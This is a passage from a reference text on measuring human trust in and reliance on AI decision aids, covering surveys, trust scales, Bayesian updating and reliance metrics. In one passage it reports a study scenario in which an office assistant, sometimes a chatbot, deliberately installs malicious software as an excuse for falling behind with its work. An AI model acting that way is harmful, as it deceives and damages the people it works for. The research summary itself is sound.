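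Convenience is another explanation. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who relied heavily on AI even though they said it hallucinates, reasons shallowly and is weak at mathematics. They used human experts less despite trusting them more. The researchers attribute this to social factors, on which AI did better than the experts. The study used interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it suggests a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that many developers also adopt AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy.

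More worryingly, people may distrust a system and still follow it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an adviser and then answer those five again. In one comparison, participants rated an AI assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 but followed it on 61% of the final questions. In a poll, these participants would have looked cautious. People may follow advice they distrust partly because distrust is hard to act on. In the AP-NORC survey, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

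Trust and use are still related. In NORC's survey, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it. When weighted by group size, these figures imply that about 20% of adults use AI with little or no trust in it, a smaller gap than Quinnipiac's. In the Pew survey, 45% of people who did not use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason, though 60% said they were just not interested. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, which is plausible, but a survey taken at one time can't show which comes first.

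### Propensity scales and attitude scales

Researchers use questionnaires with several statements about the same thing so that misreading one matters less. A propensity scale measures how inclined a person is to trust a whole class of things. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) collected 609 items from 52 existing scales, sorted them and had experts rate them, which led to a 14-item questionnaire and a six-item short form. Both are answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The items cover expectations of competence, benevolence and integrity, and a "trusting stance", which is a readiness to trust in uncertain situations and feel comfortable about it. One of the competence items collected was "Automated technological systems are very capable". Some items are negatively worded, so their scores have to be reversed before averaging, with a 2 becoming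 a 4.

The paper distinguishes propensity to trust from trust in an individual system and from the intention to rely on that system. Anyone choosing a scale can check its wording for the same distinction. The item "I generally have faith in automated technological systems" measures trust in a class of systems. If a product's name replaced "automated technological systems", the item would measure trust in that product.

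Attitude scales cover more than trust. Schepman and Rodway's General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (2020) has 20 statements, again with five answer options. Twelve are positive, such as "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence", and eight are negative, such as "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous". Researchers reverse the scores on the negative items, so a high score on either subscale means a more favourable view. Schepman and Rodway advise against adding the subscales together. A person can be both impressed by AI and frightened of it. If she thinks AI is dangerous because it works so well, a hospital can't use her low score on the negative subscale to predict whether she will believe its diagnostic aid.

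The short propensity form is the better choice for most workplace purposes. An attitude scale is useful for finding out whether staff object to AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as surveillance or lost jobs.

### The Jian scale and its successors

The best-known questionnaire on trust in one automated system comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). People rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are favourable, such as "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system". The usual score is the mean of all 12 ratings, with each distrust rating first subtracted from 8.

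The scale has several known weaknesses. The five distrust statements come first and may influence later answers. The scale treats familiarity as part of trust, but a doctor can be very familiar with an aid she has learned to ignore. The statement "The system has integrity" attributes a moral quality to software. None of the statements refers to a specific task, so a radiologist who trusts an aid on pneumonia and distrusts it on fractures has to average the two.

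The single score also treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* tested the scale with 1,485 people who watched a trustworthy or an untrustworthy AI, and found evidence that trust and distrust are separate and can coexist. Suppose one doctor gives every favourable statement a 6 and every distrust statement a 5, because she finds the aid accurate but suspects the manufacturer. Her score is 4.75. A colleague with no strong feelings, who gives every favourable statement a 5 and averages 3.6 on the distrust statements, also scores 4.75. Reporting trust and distrust separately would distinguish the two doctors without requiring more data.

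The same study supported the quality of a newer eight-item scale by Hoffman and colleagues (2023), written for AI that explains its outputs. This scale also measures more than trust, since one item is about how quickly the system works. McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, reduced the Jian scale to three items for settings where staff have to answer often. Scores on the short version changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy an AI system was, and predicted people's intentions to rely on it about as well as the full scale did. People may not act on those intentions, but the short version is more useful in a busy clinic if staff would skip the 12-item scale.

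### Asking for a number

None of these scales can show whether people trust a system too much or too little, and better wording will not fix this. Suppose the radiologists in a department give their aid a mean trust rating of 5 out of 7. That may be too little trust if the aid is right in 95% of cases and too much if it is right in 60%, but the rating has no unit that would allow a comparison with either figure. Converting it to a percentage doesn't help. Five is 71% of seven and two thirds of the way from 1 to 7, but neither number is anyone's estimate of the aid's accuracy.

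Users can be asked directly, "Of the next 100 answers of this kind, how many will be right?" Their estimate can then be compared with the system's measured accuracy. Suppose the radiologists expect 90 on average, and the aid then gets 78 of 100 checked cases right. They have overestimated its accuracy by 12 percentage points, and it makes more than twice as many errors as they expected (22 instead of 10). Chance doesn't explain the difference, because the aid's true accuracy is probably between 69% and 85%. The manager now knows roughly how much the radiologists overestimate the aid. The mean rating of 5 couldn't show this, because it could have been the same whether the aid got 78 or 95 cases right.

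Jones and colleagues provide some evidence that people can estimate how often an adviser has been wrong. After participants took advice from other people, their estimates of how often an adviser had erred followed the adviser's record, but their ratings of the adviser's reliability did not. Because the advisers were human, this is only weak evidence about AI.

An average estimate can hide individual errors that cancel out. Suppose a system gets 78 answers right, and five radiologists expect 98, 95, 75, 62 and 60. Their mean estimate is 78, so the department looks perfectly calibrated, but the individual estimates are off by about 15 points on average. Two of the radiologists are likely to accept too much of the system's advice and two to reject too much, so a report should give the average size of the individual errors as well as the average estimate.

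When measuring how often someone expects an aid to be right, the kind of case matters as much as the number. If a disease is rare, an aid can be right in 95% of all cases even though about five in six of its alarms are false. A doctor who expects it to be right in 95 of 100 cases is correct about the aid overall but may be badly wrong about its alarms. She needs to answer two questions: how many of the next 100 patients it flags will have the disease, and how many of the next 100 it clears will not have it?

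A correct estimate can also be a lucky guess. Baltes and colleagues describe how philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which matches what the system can do, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. A doctor who guessed the correct figure of 78 has well-grounded trust without justification, while one who has read forged test results may be justified in an estimate that is wrong. Asking doctors what their estimate is based on takes a minute and shows whether it comes from the supplier's brochure, a colleague's story or last month's cases.

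### How well stated trust predicts trust and reliance

Merritt and Ilgen (2008) had 255 students look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage with the help of an automated aid. The students answered the same six trust items at different times. Their answers measured a disposition to trust before they knew the aid, and a judgement based on its history once they did. These two kinds of trust were related differently to other variables. Students also perceived the same aid differently, and their perceptions explained 52% of the variation in trust beyond what the aid's actual characteristics explained. General trust is therefore informative about trust in a particular system mainly at the start, when the person has little other information.

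Later work on propensity supports a link of this kind. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* found that people's propensity to trust technology was more closely related to technology-related outcomes than their propensity to trust other people was. Questionnaire items about technology will therefore be better than items about human nature at predicting how staff will receive an aid.

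Merritt and Ilgen concluded that propensity to trust machines could improve predictions of when people use automation. But *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites later studies in which propensity did not predict reliance on AI assistance. Its researchers instead asked participants after each decision how much they trusted an assistant, then looked at what participants did on the next decision. They report that participants rejected right advice more often when trust was low and accepted wrong advice more often when it was high. Trust in a particular system, measured just before a decision, is more likely to predict that decision than a personality trait measured weeks earlier.

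Even a recent rating of trust in the particular system explains only a minority of the variation in how often people follow it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, reports a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust in the system and how often they followed it, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. But the study also reports correlations for the separate groups, who saw different explanations or none, and those are all negative, from −0.17 to −0.35. Both results can be correct if some groups trusted the system more on average and also followed it more, while within each group the more trusting people followed it less. Otherwise there is a mistake in the signs. Either way, the overall correlation is not a sound basis for predicting which of two colleagues with the same aid will follow it more often.

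One participant's remark, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", suggests why the link might be weak. Low trust may change how people reach a decision more than what they decide. If a system is right 90% of the time, a user who trusts it completely accepts all its claims, while a user who has no trust in it but checks every claim perfectly accepts 90%. Their acceptance rates differ by only ten percentage points, and all of that difference consists of errors the second user caught.

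A rating of trust in one system leaves out the alternatives, which also matter when people decide whether to rely on it. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. The students had rated their trust in AI below their trust in their peers (3.16 against 3.58), but they chose AI more often than peers, mainly for factual questions. Those with less trust in people were more likely to choose AI. The sample is small and the choices were hypothetical, but the pattern fits the rule that relying on a system makes sense when its answer is likely to be better than the one people would otherwise have.

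Questionnaires and records of decisions can't replace each other. Baltes and colleagues criticise software companies for treating the rate at which developers accept generated code as a measure of trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* adds that a person may trust a system highly simply because it agrees with her.

### A short protocol

1. Before staff see the aid, give the six-item propensity form to everyone who will be expected to use it, with a one-sentence definition of AI. Include the people who are likely to refuse. A survey of keen users alone will make the department look more trusting than it is. Use the results to plan the introduction, and don't try to predict any individual's decisions from them.

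2. After the introduction and before the first real case, name the product, the version and the task. For each important kind of case, ask how many of the next 100 answers will be right, how many the person would get right alone, and what the estimates are based on.

3. At the same sitting, ask separately whose interests the aid serves, and whether staff have the time and the authority to overrule it.

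4. After about 100 cases with known outcomes, repeat the questions from step 2 in the same words, and compare each person's estimates with the record for the same kind of case. Add the three-item trust scale if a comparison with published studies would be useful.

5. Ask again whenever the supplier changes the version or the hospital changes its equipment or its mix of patients, because the old estimates refer to a system that no longer exists in that form.

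The answers are best collected under a code that links them to the decision log but hides names from managers. A doctor who thinks her employer wants enthusiasm for the new system will probably report more of it than she has.

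## How experience with one system changes trust in it and in others

A radiologist who expected her aid to get 80 of its next 100 answers right will probably revise that estimate after a month of using it. How much she should revise it depends on how much evidence she had at first and how much she gained during the month. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two, and researchers compare people's actual revisions with it.

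### How far a belief should move

When answers are either right or wrong, the rule usually takes the form of the Beta-binomial model, which treats a starting belief as a record of imaginary cases. Suppose the radiologist's 80% counts as 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and she then sees the aid get 6 of 10 real cases right. The combined record is 14 right answers out of 20, so she should now expect the aid to be right 70% of the time, whatever order the cases came in. If she changed her estimate by only half as much as she should, it would be 75%.

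The number of imaginary cases represents how firmly she holds the belief. A colleague who also starts at 80%, but has read a large trial of the aid, might treat his figure as worth 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The same ten cases should lower his estimate only to 78%, so a manager who notices that he has barely changed his mind can't conclude that he is stubborn.

We can tell how firm a user's belief about an aid's accuracy is by asking how accurate she would expect it to be if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. If her belief is equivalent to having seen 10 imaginary cases, 8 right and 2 wrong, she should say 82% (9 in 11) and 73% (8 in 11). The gap between the two answers is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of imaginary cases. A gap of 9 points therefore implies about 10 cases, and a gap of 20 points only 4.

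In this example, one error lowers the user's trust by 7 points, while one success raises it by 2. She already expected the aid to be right, so she learns little from a success, and the difference is not a prejudice against machines. If an experiment finds that people react more strongly to a good system's errors than to its successes, that alone does not show bias.

### One assistant, three tasks

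Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people with this benchmark. They gave 240 American adults one simulated assistant for three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten trials of each task, and the order of the tasks varied. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, even if they had not used it, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

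Within a task, participants updated in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own replies to the two hypothetical questions implied they should (0.52 of the Bayesian step). Many of those replies failed basic consistency checks, and the strictest analysis kept only 3,430 updates, though looser rules gave similar figures of 0.47 to 0.49. Random noise in the replies would also make people appear to update more slowly than they do, so "half" is a rough figure. Ten trials are too few to show whether people eventually catch up.

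Participants also carried beliefs about the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next, depending on the statistical model. Two people who finished the first task expecting 40% and 80% accuracy would start the second about 12 to 17 points apart, even though the assistant was about to do the same thing for both. After accounting for a participant's belief at the end of the previous task, the assistant's true accuracy on that task did not help predict the participant's starting belief in the next.

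Biswas and colleagues treat all of this carry-over as an error because accuracy on one task was unrelated to accuracy on the next, but participants could not have known that. Someone who sees an unfamiliar assistant fail at grammar has learned something about how carefully its makers tested it, and might reasonably expect its travel plans to be worse too.

Each additional 10 points of belief in the assistant raised the odds of a participant handing over the question by about 21%, while each additional 10 points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%, in both cases holding the other factor constant. The effect of belief was weakest for the picture questions, where people already handed over most of the work.

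General trust affected how accurate participants expected the assistant to be at the start of a task. They expected accuracy to be about 8 points higher for each additional point they scored on a five-point scale of propensity to trust automation. This figure is an average across the starts of all three tasks, including those participants began after seeing the assistant work on a different one. Participants with higher AI literacy also expected higher accuracy at the start.

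The scripted answers made it possible to calculate the benchmark, but they limit what the experiment can show about ordinary use. A real assistant's accuracy varies with the wording of a request, and users often don't find out whether an answer was right. Each accuracy level was also used in only one task, so a difference between the grammar and picture tasks could come from the tasks themselves rather than from accuracy.

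### Why a few errors can end use

This slow learning seems to contradict a better-known finding. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms the alternative. Longoni, Cian and Kyung explain in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023) that people in this research had no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they knew nothing about how well either performed. After seeing mistakes, they reduced their reliance on an algorithm more than on a person.

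The two findings are compatible, because one concerns beliefs and the other choices. Suppose the radiologist thinks that she is right in 77% of cases. She relies on the aid while she expects it to be right in 80% of cases, and stops when her estimate falls to 75%. Her estimate has fallen by only 5 points, half of what the evidence warranted, but that is enough to reverse her choice. If she is actually right in only 65% of cases, she has overestimated her own accuracy and, as a result, abandoned an aid that was more accurate than she was.

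Belief in a system's reliability can also collapse after a single error, and Bayes' rule sometimes requires this. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research suggesting that people often expect near-perfect performance from algorithms and lose trust in them faster after errors, regardless of how serious the error was. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 90% chance that an aid works properly and is right 99% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is broken and right only half the time. She expects 94% accuracy overall. After a single error, the chance that the aid is broken rises to 85%, because a broken aid errs fifty times as often as a working one, and her expected accuracy falls to 57%. She reasoned correctly from her beliefs, but she may have been wrong to assume that software either works or doesn't, since most decision aids are moderately good and sometimes fail.

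Ten right answers in a row would bring the doctor's estimate back to about 99%, but if she stops opening the aid, she gets no more evidence about it and her low opinion can last indefinitely. This could not happen in the three-task experiment because participants saw the assistant's answer in every trial.

Longoni and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment led by Berger in which reliance fell no more for an algorithm than for a human adviser if the algorithm could learn. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its advice, and that their preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they saw the algorithm's performance as a series of individual results instead of an average.

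Trust is more likely to change gradually when people see every outcome and expect a mixed record. People are more likely to sharply reduce their use of a system when they expect it to be nearly perfect or have an alternative they think is about as good. These explanations come from comparing separate experiments, and none is an established cause of the difference.

After a system makes an error, people's stated trust in it may also change more than their reliance on it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors and then measured their reliance. In that study, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), reliance fell less than stated trust, and over-reliance persisted. A manager who hears complaints after a failure should check the decision log before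 concluding that staff have stopped using the aid.

Some people avoid algorithms for reasons other than accuracy. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates aversion based on beliefs about an algorithm's ability from a dislike of choosing an algorithm, whatever its ability. A better track record may not change that dislike.

### Mistakes that no person would make

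People don't treat all errors alike, as the examples so far have done. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) proposes that people judge an AI system by what is easy or difficult for humans, a habit the paper calls human projection.

The habit usually works with people. Suppose a teacher thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils get 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and weak pupils get 80% and 20%. If the pupil fails a hard question, the chance that he is strong falls from 50% to 33%. If he fails an easy one instead, it falls to 9%, because strong pupils almost never fail easy questions. Similarly, the teacher learns more from a correct answer to a hard question than from a correct answer to an easy one.

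This reasoning fails if questions that are easier for people are not also easier for the machine. In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice questions from international school tests. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it missed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty for people. A wrong answer to an easy question was therefore no worse a sign of its overall accuracy than a wrong answer to a hard one.

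The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and another 222 to predict the answers of a randomly chosen person. For each 10 points by which a question was harder for people, participants lowered their estimate of the human's chance of success by 6.5 points and ChatGPT's by 3.2. They partly recognized that ChatGPT was different, but didn't realize that a question's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would answer it correctly. They lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more when they saw it fail a question that was easy for people, and raised them more when they saw it succeed on a hard one.

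Another experiment shows how projection can lead to too much reliance as well as too little. Participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI on two sets of questions. The AI was right 66% of the time on both sets, while humans were right 78% of the time on the easier set and 23% on the harder one. After each choice, participants learned only whether their pick was right. They then decided which to use for ten more questions of each kind.

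| Final decision | Expected right answers in 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Humans for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| Humans for easy questions, AI for hard ones | 14.4 |

In one version, the AI had a name and seemed to type out its answers, and the instructions described it as an active agent. In the other, it was a "black box". Of those who met the humanlike version, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% of those who met the black box. The groups had only 59 and 58 members, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Still, the pattern fits the theory that people who think of the AI as a kind of person infer that if it is good at hard questions, it must be good at easy ones too.

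Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection with Dewey, a chatbot for parents. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. The answers were all equally useless, but some of the errors were more humanlike. For example, advice on baby food and advice on where to install a car seat are both useless to someone who asks which car seat to buy, but a person might misunderstand the question and give the installation advice. Participants who saw the less humanlike errors lost more trust. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike errors. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it, so the effect on actual use rests on very few people.

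ChatGPT 3.5 is out of date, and a current model's errors may match what people find difficult more closely than its errors did, or less closely. The findings about how people reason do not depend on this. A radiologist will be tempted to dismiss an aid that misses a fracture any student would have seen, but she should first check whether it also misses the subtle fractures she needs it for.

### From one component to the whole system

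Many products combine several aids, and a fault in one can reduce trust in the rest. Keller and Rice (2010) distinguished component-specific trust, in which a person judges each aid by its own record, from system-wide trust, in which she judges them together. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes Keller and Rice's experiment. Participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges, each with an automated aid they could follow or ignore. Depending on the condition, each aid was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. An unreliable aid on one gauge made participants trust the other gauge's aid less, even if that aid was reliable.

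The sample was small and came from one university, and the faulty aid made up half of the system. Later experiments therefore used more gauges, but trust still fell across the system when one of four aids was faulty (Rice and Geels, 2010) and when one of eight was (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013). In the second of these experiments, false alarms spread distrust more than missed problems did. This matters for diagnostic aids because, when a disease is rare, even a fairly accurate aid can produce mostly false alarms.

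Rice and colleagues found the same effect when people only imagined a failure. They asked some of 94 participants to picture a flight on which the oxygen masks came down by mistake, and the others to picture the flight without the fault. Those who imagined the fault also gave lower trust ratings to other equipment on the aircraft, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. A second study with 120 people used a faulty fuel light in a rental car and had a similar result. Of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, only a tendency to feel negative when automated devices fail predicted how much trust people lost.

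These people may have been reasonable. All they knew about the landing gear was that it belonged to the same aircraft, and an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may neglect other things. The drone experiment is better evidence of a mistake because participants trusted the good aid less even though they could watch it perform.

### From one system to others

Distrust can also spread to systems that other organisations have built. Longoni and colleagues investigated this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story in which either an algorithm or a person had mistakenly cut a disabled Arkansas woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Participants with a background in technology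 showed a similar difference in a study of fraud detection (5.30 against 4.78), and knowing more about AI did not reduce the effect.

The researchers call this algorithmic transference and argue that it arises because people see algorithms as more alike than humans. In their second study, participants rated the algorithms' similarity at 5.60 out of 7 and the humans' at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the transference. In another study, some participants also read that the states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. The expected failure of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the figure for a person. The added information nearly gave participants the answer, but the result suggests that a general dislike of algorithms was not the whole explanation.

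Transference also disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision in the second state. This is reassuring for hospitals that keep a doctor in charge, perhaps too reassuring, because a person who checks the output may still miss errors.

The effect could discourage people from applying for benefits they need. Some people read about an algorithm's failure in another state and were asked to imagine needing disability benefits that an algorithm calculated in their own state. They said they would be less likely to apply than people who had read about a human failure and would deal with a human official. The studies measured only predictions and intentions, and most of the differences were between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale.

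Direct experience may have a similar effect. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, had people work with several algorithms on different tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues, when one performed poorly, participants became less willing to use the other, unrelated algorithms. The proposed explanation is that a bad experience lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. *One Bad Apple* is a short conference paper with one survey-based experiment, so it adds only modest support.

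Misconduct by one AI can worsen people's moral judgements of AI systems in general. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two studies in which participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the first study, with 720 people, the misconduct made participants think worse of chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants judged "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The misconduct still harmed judgements of AIs but no longer affected judgements of humans.

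Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a more uniform group than humans. The amount of prior evidence may also matter. People have known hundreds of other people, so one bad human assistant hardly changes their opinion of humanity, but their opinion of AI may rest on a few encounters and some news stories. The study measured how likely people thought AIs were to act morally or immorally and how much moral concern they thought AIs deserved, but it did not measure reliance.

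### When generalising is reasonable

Evidence about one system should affect trust in another to the extent that both are likely to fail for the same reason. The Beta-binomial model can express this by counting each case from the first system as a fraction of a case for the second. Suppose a doctor's belief about a new fracture aid is equivalent to having seen 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and she has just seen a chest aid get only 10 of 20 cases right. If the two products have nothing in common, she should still expect the fracture aid to be right 80% of the time. If she gives the chest cases half weight, she should expect 65%, and if she gives them full weight, 60%. The fraction is difficult to choose and depends on what caused the failures.

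| Likely cause of the failure | Where else to expect it |
| --- | --- |
| The underlying model misreads a kind of case | Products built on the same version of that model |
| The supplier's instructions or reference database contain an error | Products that use the same instructions or database |
| The hospital's scanner produces poor images | Any aid that reads images from that scanner |
| The supplier concealed a known fault | Everything that supplier sells |

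Two products with different names and prices may be built on the same model. If the model confuses two drugs, both products may confuse them, and a pharmacist who treats the products as independent will trust them too much. Their agreement should also give her little reassurance, since counting it as extra evidence may be the double counting that Amin and colleagues describe. But one supplier may connect the model to an up-to-date drug database while the other does not, and a failure caused by the missing database is no reason to distrust the product that has one.

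A department can test this directly by running the second product on the cases the first got wrong and on a sample of those it got right. If the second product fails far more often on the first group, the two products share weaknesses, though some of the overlap will come from cases that are hard for any system. If its error rate is about the same in both groups, knowing where the first product fails does little to predict where the second will.

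The same reasoning applies to success. An assistant's ability to write fluent letters is weak evidence that it can do arithmetic. People complain less when trust carries over in this way, because nobody reports an undeserved good impression until something goes wrong.

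## Measuring selective reliance from decisions

A radiologist can estimate an aid's accuracy correctly and still accept the wrong claims, so measuring how well she chooses which claims to accept requires looking at her decisions. In the standard procedure, she gives her own answer for each case, sees the system's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as her first. Once a biopsy or follow-up has shown what the patient had, an evaluator marks all three answers as right or wrong.

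*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes this procedure from research on advice between people and explains why it needs the first answer. If a doctor's final answer matches a correct recommendation, she may have recognised good advice, or she may have thought the same before she saw it. Similarly, without her first answer, nobody can tell whether the advice led her to a wrong diagnosis or she would have made it anyway.

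The examples below use Anna and Ben, who each accept about 65% of the advice that contradicts them in the 1,000 yes/no cases described earlier. We assume that both keep their answer whenever the system agrees with it.

### Eight possible outcomes

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight outcomes. The codes below list them in that order, with 0 for wrong and 1 for right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis group the labels that researchers use into three views.

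| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong (000) | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong, wrong, right (001) | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right, wrong (010) | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 77 | 33 |
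| Wrong, right, right (011) | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 143 | 187 |
| Right, wrong, wrong (100) | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 78 | 34 |
| Right, wrong, right (101) | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 42 | 86 |
| Right, right, wrong (110) | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
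| Right, right, right (111) | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 580 | 580 |

The traditional view ignores the first answer, so it counts the 80 cases in the top row as over-reliance even though Anna and Ben had made the same mistakes before they saw any advice.

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, who leave out the four outcomes in which the person's first answer and the advice agree. If her final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the system or on herself. If her final answer is different, she has relied on neither.

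Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, proposed the dominance view, which keeps all eight outcomes. To study how far a system influences human judgement, they separated harmful influence (automation bias) from helpful influence (algorithm appreciation). The labels are easy to misread. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" means that someone replaced her own wrong answer with the system's right one, which is not over-reliance in the sense used elsewhere in this reference.

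Cases where the doctor and the system agree still give some information. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) also considers changes in confidence. A doctor has responded well if she becomes more confident in a right answer after the system confirms it, or less confident in a wrong one. To use this, an evaluator has to ask for her confidence both before and after the advice.

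### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate and the switch rate are the simplest measures:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all cases

switch rate = first answers changed to match the advice / all first answers that contradicted it

Anna's final answer matches the advice in 881 of 1,000 cases, and so does Ben's. Both switch to the system's answer in 221 of the 340 cases (65%) in which it contradicts them. Their scores are identical on both measures, even though Ben makes 88 fewer mistakes, because neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

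Switch rates from different papers may not be comparable, because researchers can divide by different totals. Campagner and colleagues define the switch fraction as it is defined here when they review earlier work, but they also use the name for their own measure, which divides by all recommendations. Anna and Ben would score 22% on that measure.

For numerical answers, the usual measure is weight of advice:

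weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a tumour at 30%, the aid puts it at 70%, and she revises her figure to 40%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. If she had moved to 20% instead, the weight would be −0.25. Some papers use the absolute values of the numerator and denominator, which gives a move away from the advice the same weight as an equal move towards it. The appendix of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* swaps the numerator and denominator.

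Weight of advice is of little use for yes/no answers because it is 1 if the person switches, 0 if she doesn't, and undefined if she agreed with the advice from the start. Like the switch rate, it measures how much people changed their answers, but not whether they were right to.

### Over-reliance and its denominators

Over-reliance and under-reliance bring in the truth. On the traditional view, with N₁₀₀ standing for the number of cases with outcome 100, and so on:

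over-reliance = (N₀₀₀ + N₁₀₀) / all cases with wrong advice

under-reliance = (N₀₁₀ + N₁₁₀) / all cases with right advice

Anna follows 158 of the 200 wrong recommendations, so her over-reliance is 79%. Ben follows 114, or 57%. Their under-reliance is 10% and 4%.

Other researchers count only the right answers that a person gave up for wrong advice. Anna gave up 78, which is 65% of the 120 cases in which she could have made this mistake. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides by all disagreements instead, which puts her over-reliance at 23%. The same decisions therefore produce an over-reliance of 79%, 65% or 23%, depending on the formula. Readers can learn very little from "over-reliance of 23%" if the paper doesn't give its formula. Guo and colleagues use another definition, based on a comparison with an ideal decision-maker.

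Schemmer and colleagues avoid this confusion by giving their two measures names of their own:

relative AI reliance = N₀₁₁ / (N₀₁₁ + N₀₁₀)

relative self-reliance = N₁₀₁ / (N₁₀₁ + N₁₀₀)

Relative AI reliance is how often someone who starts with a wrong answer and receives correct advice ends with the correct answer. Anna scores 143/220, or 0.65, and Ben scores 187/220, or 0.85. Relative self-reliance is how often someone who starts with the correct answer and receives wrong advice keeps the correct answer. Anna scores 42/120, or 0.35, and Ben scores 86/120, or 0.72. As defined in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), both measures require a correct final answer, so a doctor gets no credit for replacing one wrong diagnosis with another.

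A study that reports only relative AI reliance or only relative self-reliance can be misleading, because a person can score 1 on the first by always accepting the AI's advice and 1 on the second by never accepting it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features had affected the system's answer, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation.

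When more than two answers are possible, the person and the system can disagree and both be wrong. For example, a doctor might suspect pneumonia and the system might suggest a blood clot in the lung when the patient has heart failure. The switch rate includes such cases, but relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave them out, so the measures no longer cover the same disagreements.

### Sensitivity and bias

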